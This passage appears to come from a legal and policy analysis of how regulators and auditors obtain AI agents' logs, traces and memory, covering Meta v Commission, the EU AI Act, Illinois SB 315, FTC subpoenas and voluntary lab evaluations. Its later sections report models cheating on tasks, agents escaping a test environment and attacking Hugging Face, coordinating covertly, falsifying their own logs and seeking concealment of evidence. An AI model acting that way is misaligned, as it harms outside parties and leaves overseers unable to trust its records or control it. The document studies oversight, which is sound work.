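Meta asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The court's president, Marc van der Woude, granted part of the suspension on October 29, 2020. He reasoned in the *Order of the President of the General Court* (2020) that a demand of this size resembled an inspection of a company's premises, where documents unrelated to business are outside the Commission's powers. He found it at least arguable that Meta deserved similar protection.

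He rejected most of the harms Meta alleged, because Commission officials owe a duty of secrecy and the Commission would have to remove the documents from its file if the decision turned out to be unlawful. But he called the harm from officials reading a stranger's medical history "immediate and irreversible", because no later judgment could make them forget it. A company asking for a suspension normally can't rely on harm to other people, but he let Meta do so because the decision forced Meta itself to search for their sensitive data and send it. An employer ordered to hand over Joan Pike's medical note could use the same argument on her behalf.

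Meta had also asked to withhold whatever its outside lawyers considered unrelated to the inquiry. The president refused, because the Commission might then never see a relevant document and would have no means of checking. He ordered this procedure instead:

1. Meta picks out the documents that are not linked to its business and that contain sensitive personal data, and sends them to the Commission separately.
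2. These documents go into a virtual data room, a restricted online space for reading them.
3. As few investigators as possible may enter, and an equal number of Meta's lawyers must be present, in person or online.
4. The investigators select what they consider relevant, and the lawyers may comment before anything goes on the file.
5. If the lawyers disagree, they may explain why, and the document stays off the file for the time being. If the disagreement continues, Meta may ask a director in the Commission's competition department to settle it.

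The main advantage of this procedure is that Meta gains little by falsely calling an embarrassing document private. Investigators still read the document in the data room, so the false label delays them but doesn't deprive them of evidence, whereas on a privilege log it would hide the text from the overseer.

The procedure does less for the people in the documents. It limits the number of readers but does not prevent the first reading, the harm the president had called irreversible. The lawyers in the room work for Meta, and nobody there represents an employee's child or doctor. The director who settles disputes belongs to the department running the investigation, which seems a poor arrangement when an investigator wants to keep a document.

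Meta had also withheld some documents from the Commission in 2019 because handing them over might waive their privilege in the United States. Van der Woude answered in the order that, under the American case law Meta cited, only voluntary disclosure waives privilege, and that disclosure under threat of daily penalties is not voluntary. He was not ruling on American law, but if American judges agree with him, a firm can show its lawyer's emails more safely to a regulator that compels disclosure than to an auditor it has hired.

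### The 2023 judgment on necessity

The Commission added the data room to its decision in December 2020, and the General Court dismissed Meta's challenge on May 24, 2023. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023) describes the judgment as the European courts' first on a search-term request.

The Commission may demand only "necessary" information. The court held that information is necessary if the Commission "could reasonably suppose", when it makes the request, that the information may help it determine whether a suspected infringement took place. This test is generous, but it requires the Commission to put its suspicion in writing. Meta complained that the decision allowed an "unfettered, general audit" of its business. The court replied that the decision gave an exhaustive list of practices, such as restricting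 rivals' access to data, and that the Commission could investigate nothing else under it. An auditor who wanted to rely on this case would have to write a similar list of suspected practices.

Meta wanted the judges to assess the demand as a whole. They refused because one vague search term would not make a precise one unlawful, and they presumed every term valid unless Meta had specifically challenged it in its original application. Meta said that going through the terms one by one would have been unreasonable, if not impossible. The court considered 17 of them, a tiny share if Reuters's source was roughly right about the total.

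The court upheld the four terms in the table because the Commission could point to a revealing email as the basis for each, and because Meta had to run them on the files of only two or three people. Meta argued that the other 13 terms caught a very large number of documents or ones it considered irrelevant. The court held that a search will inevitably catch some irrelevant documents and that this alone does not make a term unnecessary.

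That is right, since a search narrow enough to return only relevant documents would almost certainly miss some. But the court did not say what share of irrelevant documents would make a search term too broad. The parties could have measured that share for each term, because Meta's lawyers had already examined all the documents by September 2020. Reading about 400 random matches for a term is enough to estimate the relevant share to within five percentage points. An auditor could sample matches for each term on a draft list and drop the worst terms before anyone hands over documents.

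The judges also declined to compare the request with an inspection, although that comparison had been central to the president's reasoning three years earlier. They thought Meta already had adequate protection, since its lawyers could read the documents before sending them, hold back privileged ones and ask the Commission to return irrelevant ones. Asking for a document's return does little for privacy, because an official may already have read it.

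### Private life and the appeal

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, and any interference with it must have a basis in law, serve a general interest and be proportionate. The General Court found the legal basis in the regulation that gives the Commission its investigative powers. Meta argued that it would break the GDPR by sending personal data that the inquiry did not need. The court answered that the GDPR allows processing needed to meet a legal obligation, and that the Commission's decision imposed one.

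A private auditor can't rely on that answer, because a contract does not create the kind of legal obligation that counts under the GDPR. The operator would have to justify the disclosure another way, and would need a further justification for health data such as Pike's diagnosis.

EU law that allows the processing of sensitive data must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and provide specific safeguards. PwC's *General Court to dismiss action by Meta Platforms against Commission's request* reports that the court considered these conditions met. The court found that the decision, including the data room, did not go beyond what was necessary.

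The data room did not cover documents that mix personal information with business, and Meta made this one of its grounds of appeal to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In the parallel Marketplace case, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024) records Meta's complaint that the Commission could demand such documents without a safeguard or filter for the personal parts. *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands* (Crofts, 2025) reports that Meta accused the investigators of "draining an ocean to catch a fish" at a hearing in November 2025. The Commission replied that it had handled sensitive data appropriately, and the court's president questioned how Meta was litigating its challenge.

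On February 26, 2026, Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed dismissing both appeals. The court's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) summarizes his view that numbers alone cannot decide whether a demand is necessary or proportionate. He also accepted that the Commission may request mixed documents outside the data room, partly because the ones Meta cited contained no sensitive data. His opinion does not bind the judges, though *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands* (Foo, 2026) reports that they usually follow such recommendations. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled.

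The Marketplace inquiry continued while the appeal was pending. PYMNTS reports that EU authorities fined Meta €797.7 million in 2024 over how it ran the service. A company may win a ruling that a regulator asked for too much, but by then officials will have read the documents and perhaps finished the case.

### Why most agent runs would miss the data room

Meta listed papers about employees' time off among its purely personal documents. On that view, Pike's note might have qualified for the data room while it was only an email in the HR manager's mailbox, although its mention of shift cover gives it some link to business. Once the agent opened the note during the run that sent Tom Reyes's letter, the text became part of a record of the firm dismissing somebody. That record is a mixed document. Under the 2020 procedure, it would go straight to the investigators with the diagnosis in it, as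 would the records of most of an agent's work.

The advocate general's opinion only weakly supports that result, since a diagnosis is the kind of sensitive data he thought Meta's mixed documents lacked. An overseer could avoid the problem by sorting an agent's records by step. The step that opened Pike's note would go into the data room, and the rest of the run would go to the overseer as usual, with any later copies of the note masked.

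### Searching for what the agent did

The Commission expected the phrase "big question" to recur because people quote each other and the same executives were discussing the same decision. A reasoning trace may contain no such recurring phrase. An auditor who searched for "which Reyes" would miss "Ana seems likelier", and one who searched for "Reyes" would get every logged copy of Pike's note.

Search terms work better on the fixed parts of a tool log, such as the tool's name, the recipient's address and the time. An auditor could ask for every run in which a search for a name returned two employees and the agent sent a message without checking with the manager. That request describes conduct, so it would find the Reyes run however the model had phrased its guess. It would also fit the General Court's test quite well, because it is based on the suspicion that the agent guesses between people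 with similar names. It would miss a run in which the guess came from stored memory and the agent never searched, so the auditor would need a separate query for messages sent after the agent loaded a memory entry about the recipient.

The demand should also specify how much material must be produced for each match. An email search returns one message and perhaps its attachments. If a match in an agent's log returns the whole run, the auditor gets every message the agent opened during it, and may receive a dozen people's correspondence when only one choice needs to be examined.

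### How long joint inspection takes

An investigator and a lawyer reading together would have needed about 1,400 hours to get through the 83,958 documents that Meta contested, at one minute per document. The actual job was smaller because many were business documents that did not qualify for the data room. That much work is tolerable in a large competition inquiry.

The data room would not work for a large operator's whole archive of agent runs. If the operator had ten million runs a year and flagged 1% of them as sensitive, one investigator and one lawyer would need about eight working years to read the flagged runs at ten minutes per run. Adding more pairs of readers would speed this up, but more people would then know about Pike's illness, and the data room is supposed to keep that number small.

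Joint inspection is practical for a sample. Even if a quarter of a random sample of 2,400 runs contained something sensitive, two people could read those 600 together in 100 hours. But a sample that size could easily miss a rare failure. To find one, the auditor would do better to run the query about conduct first and inspect only the sensitive matches jointly.

A private auditor would also need someone to do the Commission director's job. The parties can name that person in the audit contract, and they should choose someone who works for neither of them, because neither has a regulator's authority.

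## What AI laws let auditors and regulators demand

The Commission's demand to Meta rested on competition law, which covers companies of every kind. Legislators have since given regulators powers specifically over AI companies, and Illinois will require the largest developers to admit an outside auditor every year. None of these laws mentions reasoning traces or stored memory, so an auditor or regulator who wants them has to argue that a broader term, such as "logs" or "materials", covers them.

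### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in employment, an area listed in the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the rules. An agent that helped choose whom to dismiss would almost certainly count as high-risk. The agent that sent Tom Reyes's letter to Ana is a harder case, because the manager had already made the decision and the Act exempts some systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task". The agent's vendor would probably claim that exemption, but a regulator could answer that picking which employee receives a dismissal letter is more than clerical work.

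The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organization that uses it the deployer. In the Reyes case, the vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the provision, the recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant.

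The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs binds providers under Article 19 and deployers under Article 26(6), and covers only logs under their control. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that other law, especially data protection law, can override Article 19. Six months may also be the maximum, since the GDPR forbids a company to keep personal data for longer than it needs. If the agent sent the letter on March 12 and Ana complained to a regulator in October, the firm might already have lawfully deleted the log.

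These duties begin on December 2, 2027 for employment systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many systems will be exempt even after those dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, exempts any high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date until its design changes significantly. A vendor that launches an HR agent in November 2027 could therefore sell it for some time without any duty to log. The amendment does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. It probably should, because a new model can behave quite differently with the same tools.

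Article 21 of the AI Act requires providers to give an authority the automatically generated logs they control if it makes a reasoned request (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). The article does not bind deployers, so a regulator would have to rely on Regulation 2019/1020 to get the Reyes log from the firm. That older EU law on product checks lets authorities require relevant documents and data from businesses, and Article 74 of the AI Act extends this power to deployers (European Commission, *Article 74*, consolidated text).

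### Are traces and memory "logs"?

The tool log fits Article 12 easily, since each call is an event and software records it automatically. Whether the reasoning trace fits is less certain, and researchers use the word "log" inconsistently. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) counts reasoning traces as part of an agent's activity log and suggests redacting personal data before including the logs in incident reports. A survey, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), treats recorded reasoning as a category separate from prompts, responses and actions.

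A regulator can argue better from the purposes in Article 12 than from either definition. A trace that shows the model guessing between two employees helps to identify a risk, and it may be the only evidence of the guess if the letter happens to reach the right person. If Article 12 is read in light of its purposes, a provider whose software already saves traces should hand them over with the other logs.

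Article 12 is much harder to read as requiring a provider to save traces in the first place, because a record of actions and errors also serves those purposes to some degree. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a requirement from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, that audit logs of certain agent actions include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. A company could record all of these without keeping any reasoning. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) also reads Article 12 narrowly. It stresses that the three purposes concern the whole system, and that the Act treats a model and the services it calls as a single system. A provider could argue from this that nobody needs a record of the steps in between.

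A technical standard may decide in practice whether providers save traces. In May 2026 the European standards body CEN sent out a draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and comments closed on August 20. Once the EU adopts such a standard, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. Most would then save traces if the final version listed them. Otherwise, few would do so because of the Act.

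Stored memory is a worse fit because it is not a record of an event, but writing or loading a memory is an event, and a system can log the text each time. Suppose the agent had stored the line "A. Reyes: leaving in spring" in August, seven months before the mistake. By March, the firm could have deleted the log of that write, even though the agent was still using the memory. If the system also logged the text whenever the agent loaded it, the March log would contain the line. The standard should require systems to log both events.

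Whether a trace or memory file counts as a "log" affects whether it must be kept more than whether an authority can obtain it. Regulation 2019/1020 lets an authority demand relevant data in any form, which probably covers any trace or memory file that still exists, but only the logging articles routinely require anyone to keep such records.

### Documentation, data sets and source code

Article 74(12) gives authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and limited to what their tasks require. The article does not list an agent's everyday runs. But if the vendor trained a new version on old runs, Joan Pike's medical note could be in a data set that a regulator may read in full.

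Source code has more protection. An authority can get it only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient. No such rule protects personal data in a training set, so an authority need not try other means before asking for data that includes Pike's diagnosis. Regulators could sensibly apply the source code rule to an agent's records, asking first for a masked tool log and then for the unmasked trace only if the log left a question open.

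Article 78 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes confidentiality on officials and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, and it specifically protects trade secrets and source code. It does not specifically mention personal data, but EU data protection law still applies. Pike benefits more from the article's second paragraph, which lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. As worded, this limit on requests is stricter than the test in *Meta v Commission*, where the Commission needed only a reasonable supposition that the information would help. No court appears to have interpreted "strictly necessary" in the AI Act yet.

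Ana Reyes cannot use any of these powers herself. But under the amended Article 77, a public body that enforces equality law may ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, for information it needs. The authority must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. This gives Ana an ally with better access than she has, but it may also put Pike's note in the files of a second public body.

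### The AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2, 2026, it has also supervised most AI systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also built the underlying model. If OpenAI had sold the HR agent, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while a national authority would supervise the firm that used the agent.

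For those systems, the office can seek information by simple request or by binding decision, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. A company may decline a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Either way, the office must state its purpose and specify the information it wants. It can also inspect premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors, and it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act.

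The office can also order a company to retain any data the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Although it is unclear whether traces count as logs, the office could order a vendor to keep them either way, but it could not recover traces that had already expired. A company that defies a binding demand for information faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

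If national law requires a warrant for an inspection, a national judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may neither review whether it is necessary nor demand the office's case file. Only the EU courts can rule on whether the office's decision was lawful.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a model provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, the office may test the model under *Article 92*. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. The detailed rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, came into force eight days later.

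The Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code and the means to inspect and change its internal state, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Without those logs, an operator cannot learn which records interest the auditor and log fewer of them the next year. However, it is also harder to check afterwards whether an evaluator improperly viewed private material.

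These evaluations cover the model but not the stored records of what deployed agents did. Giving the model invented tasks protects privacy, because the new traces contain nobody's medical notes, but an evaluator can't learn from them why the letter went to Ana. To obtain the original trace, the Commission would have to show under Article 91 that it needed the trace to assess the model provider's compliance, and one misdirected letter would hardly be enough.

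If the Commission proposes a fine, the provider's named outside lawyers and experts may normally see the whole file, on terms much like attorneys' eyes only. The provider itself sees the documents that the Commission cites, with confidential parts masked. The Commission may require whoever submitted a document to mark those parts and briefly describe each redaction, as in a privilege log. If the submitter doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, so Pike would again depend on a company to claim confidentiality on her behalf.

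### The Illinois audit

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which Wilson Sonsini describes as the first state AI law to require companies to hire independent auditors. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must have an auditor check every year whether it complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

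A misdirected letter falls far below that threshold. Agents' records can still matter to the audit because the framework must cover the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Suppose a frontier developer ran the HR agent, and the agent got around a control that blocked it from sending dismissal letters. The auditor could reasonably ask for the record of that run, including Pike's note, to check whether the company had responded as it promised in its framework.

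The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. That phrase is broad enough to include traces and memory, whether or not they count as logs. The developer may make the auditor read the materials on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copying to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The bill does not list the privacy of people in the records as a reason for these restrictions, so the developer's best argument for masking Pike's name is that the auditor does not reasonably need it. The GDPR's minimisation principle would lead to the same result, but in Illinois the argument rests on the words "reasonably necessary".

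Restricting auditors' notes could also damage the audit. An auditor who cannot write down what happened in a 40-step run will struggle to defend a finding about it, and next year's auditor will be unable to check that finding. Reading on the premises protects Pike almost as well, so developers should have to justify any further restriction, though the bill does not require them to.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow.

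It is less clear whether the regulators may see the whole report. The bill lets them request it "subject to the redactions permitted" for publication, but another clause exempts any unredacted version they hold from public-records requests, which suggests the drafters expected them to have one. The same clause exempts any of the auditor's working papers that reach the regulators, so a member of the public could not obtain Pike's note from them through a records request.

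The auditor cannot force the developer to produce a document. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The listed violations include failing to have an audit but not, specifically, withholding material from the auditor. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the promised access is not the audit the law requires.

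The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although the bill bars either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor's main leverage is the report, which must describe the nature of the information reviewed. If the auditor wrote that the developer withheld its agents' traces, the developer would find the statement awkward to publish and, since it reveals no secret, hard to justify redacting.

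### California, New York and Congress

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows two earlier ones, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. Akerman, another law firm, points out that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

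California allows 15 days to report an ordinary incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Faster notice matters if traces expire, but it does not give the state the traces. An Illinois report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. In all three states, an attorney general who wanted the agent's log would have to rely on general investigative powers.

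Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

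The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It could change access to agents' records more than the other two, because an on-site evaluator might see a trace before it expired and would not need to know in advance which run to request. It could also give the evaluator continuous access to other people's data, which calls for stricter limits than a single request does.

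### The FTC and the *Morton Salt* test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand records without an AI statute. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency had also demanded testimony. The investigation rests on the FTC's long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices.

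Courts are much more lenient towards such demands than towards a litigant's requests. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had told salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The producers challenged its authority and called the demand an unreasonable search. The Supreme Court sided with the agency, comparing it to a grand jury, which may investigate on mere suspicion of a violation or "just because it wants assurance" that there is none. A demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is definite enough, and the information is reasonably relevant.

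The FTC therefore does not have to satisfy Rule 26's six factors. It can ask the "subject-matter" questions that a litigant no longer can, so its position is closer to an auditor's. The burden of complying still matters, but in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required the company to show that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal business. Exporting a year of agent logs would not do that to a large AI company.

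Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to show that the inquiry is outside the FTC's authority, since a company that advertises safeguards it does not use may be deceiving its customers. A request for the traces from a named incident would be definite and plainly relevant to whether the company had described the incident accurately. A demand for every trace from 2026 would be much easier to resist, because most would be irrelevant to any safety claim. A request for all runs that set off an internal alarm falls between the two, but it would probably succeed even if most of the alarms were false.

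*Morton Salt* concerned a company's reports about its own business, not other people's medical notes. In *In re McVane* (1995), a banking regulator had demanded financial records about the families of a failed bank's directors. The federal appeals court for New York held that the regulator had to show more than relevance to get the records of relatives who were not under investigation. The same reasoning would help Pike, but a court might apply it only to personal records that an agency seeks deliberately, and the note would turn up by accident.

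In consumer protection cases, the FTC compels disclosure through civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Federal law exempts the material companies hand over from disclosure under public-records requests, but the FTC may share it with other law enforcement bodies that promise confidentiality and may not withhold it from Congress. A company that objects must first petition the FTC. If it loses and still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.

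| Power | Scope | Trigger | Safeguards for third parties | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs, documentation and development data; source code as a last resort | Reasoned request for logs or code; relevance and necessity for the rest | Strict necessity, deletion after use, data protection law | National courts |
| AI Act, AI Office powers over systems | Records, explanations and premises | A stated purpose; reasonable suspicion to open a formal investigation | Strict necessity; use only under the AI Act | EU courts |
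| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Model documentation and access to the model | Need to assess compliance, or a systemic risk | Experts' confidentiality; masking if the submitter marks the data | EU courts |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Whatever the auditor reasonably needs | Annual, without suspicion | None specific to privacy; public-records exemption | No special procedure; the attorney general may sue |
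| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incident reports, not logs | A new model or an incident | Reports need little personal data | Defense against a state lawsuit |
| FTC demand | Documents and testimony from most businesses | The agency's decision to investigate | Confidentiality rules; possibly *McVane* | Petition to the FTC, then federal court |

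## Outside evaluators and incident reviews at AI companies

The most detailed published accounts of why AI agents misbehaved have come from voluntary agreements rather than from any of these laws. An AI company invites outside researchers in, decides what they may read, and usually keeps some control over what they publish. Most of the records come from tests and the company's own internal work, so they contain less about people like Joan Pike than a firm's mailbox would, and the companies worry mainly about protecting their own secrets.

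### Raw traces under a nondisclosure agreement

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had let METR read the model's raw reasoning traces, which customers normally see only in summary. METR tried to estimate the length of software task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test results that OpenAI had shared.

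OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found this reassuring, since a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably notice something worse. But it warned that a future model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection, and that no ordinary test before release could determine whether it had without deep access to the company's internal systems.

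The nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the post. METR says both sides understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. That warning is fair, because a company has little reason to break an informal understanding when the conclusion is reassuring.

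Anthropic has asked outsiders to check its redactions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger of the company's models acting harmfully on their own, and Anthropic published METR's independent review with it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. In an April risk report, Anthropic promised that some outside reviewers would see the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

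Like a judge examining a doubtful entry in a privilege log, such a reviewer can check whether a passage was properly withheld, but cannot order it restored. An operator that masks an agent's traces could accept the same check. A reviewer could compare the masked and unmasked copies of the Reyes run, excluding the lawyer's email, and confirm that the firm had hidden Pike's diagnosis and not the model's guess about the recipient.

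Later in the summer, OpenAI let two outsiders spend three weeks testing how it monitors its own agents for misbehavior. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the work. Rein works for METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research, another safety group. They had access to OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report for OpenAI's staff describes several weaknesses. Secrecy is easier to defend here than in most of the cases above, because a full public account would help anyone who wanted to defeat the monitoring.

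### Six days with the Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's premises. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

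About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to post messages to one another, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their traces and messages suggested that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data they had to submit. But they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting it in an unintended way. An investigator who saw only the tool calls might have concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

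OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had built the dataset and pointed out that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule. The set included every ExploitGym run by the two main models between July 7 and 13 that mentioned the message board's location. An operator has less room to omit damaging runs when it follows a mechanical rule like this than when it searches for whatever it considers relevant.

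The investigators then checked the transcripts against a separate record, the board itself. They drew 100 messages at random from it and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so they could be confident that no large part was missing. An auditor of an HR agent could do the same with the firm's outgoing mail, by picking 100 messages that the agent sent and asking for the record of the run that produced each one.

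The agents had also falsified some of their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the log showed different commands from the ones the agent had run. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, an overseer can't assume that a tool log is accurate just because software writes it automatically, and has good reason to ask for a second record that the agent cannot change, such as the mail server's.

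Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for the whole set. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. A rival company's model could recheck a sample, but OpenAI would have to share those transcripts with a competitor.

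OpenAI also limited the questions. The two sides agreed on seven, including one that OpenAI added, and excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and how the behavior had arisen in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of only July 7 to 13. The investigators give the formal review period as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later.

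By either account, the review left out the following week, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The omission also weakened the evidence from the period it did cover, because OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained access that could have let them alter it. The investigators thought such tampering unlikely but had no transcripts from that week to check.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It let the investigators publish only 30 of the more than 100 snippets of raw reasoning in their private report, so they paraphrased some of the others. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Every redacted audit should carry a statement like this, because it lets someone who has seen the missing material tell readers whether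 it matters.

The investigators also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. The NTSB does not have this concern after a crash because it doesn't need the airline's invitation to investigate.

### The EU code and graded access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives evaluators better terms, at least on paper. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter calls for independent evaluators to test the most capable models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or its developer searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, developers should give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, along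 with both versions' chains of thought where available.

Under the code, companies must also not retaliate against these evaluators if the evaluators follow certain rules. Evaluators must not deliberately use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they may collect only what is necessary, may not share it and must delete it as soon as the law allows. A company's disclosure policy should normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms put evaluators in a much stronger position than METR was in in June. But like the AI Act's model evaluations, the code does not cover stored records of agents' past runs, so an evaluator relying on it could not demand the transcripts of the July attack.

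Two proposals from January 2026 try to replace vague phrases such as "adequate access" with defined levels. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al.) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts and receive minimal information about the model, while at the highest they can examine its internal workings and receive comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditor.

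Access levels would make reviews easier to compare. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fall in the middle of the first scale, since METR read raw reasoning but does not list the model's internals among what OpenAI provided. For outsiders like Pike, though, giving an auditor deeper access to the model on invented tasks is less intrusive than letting the auditor read the firm's tool log. An audit contract should therefore set access to the model and access to stored runs separately.

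### Why customers see only summaries

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. It argued that a trace is informative for monitoring only if the company does not train it to follow policy or please users, and that it should not show users such unaltered text directly. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because such training could lead a model to conceal its intentions.

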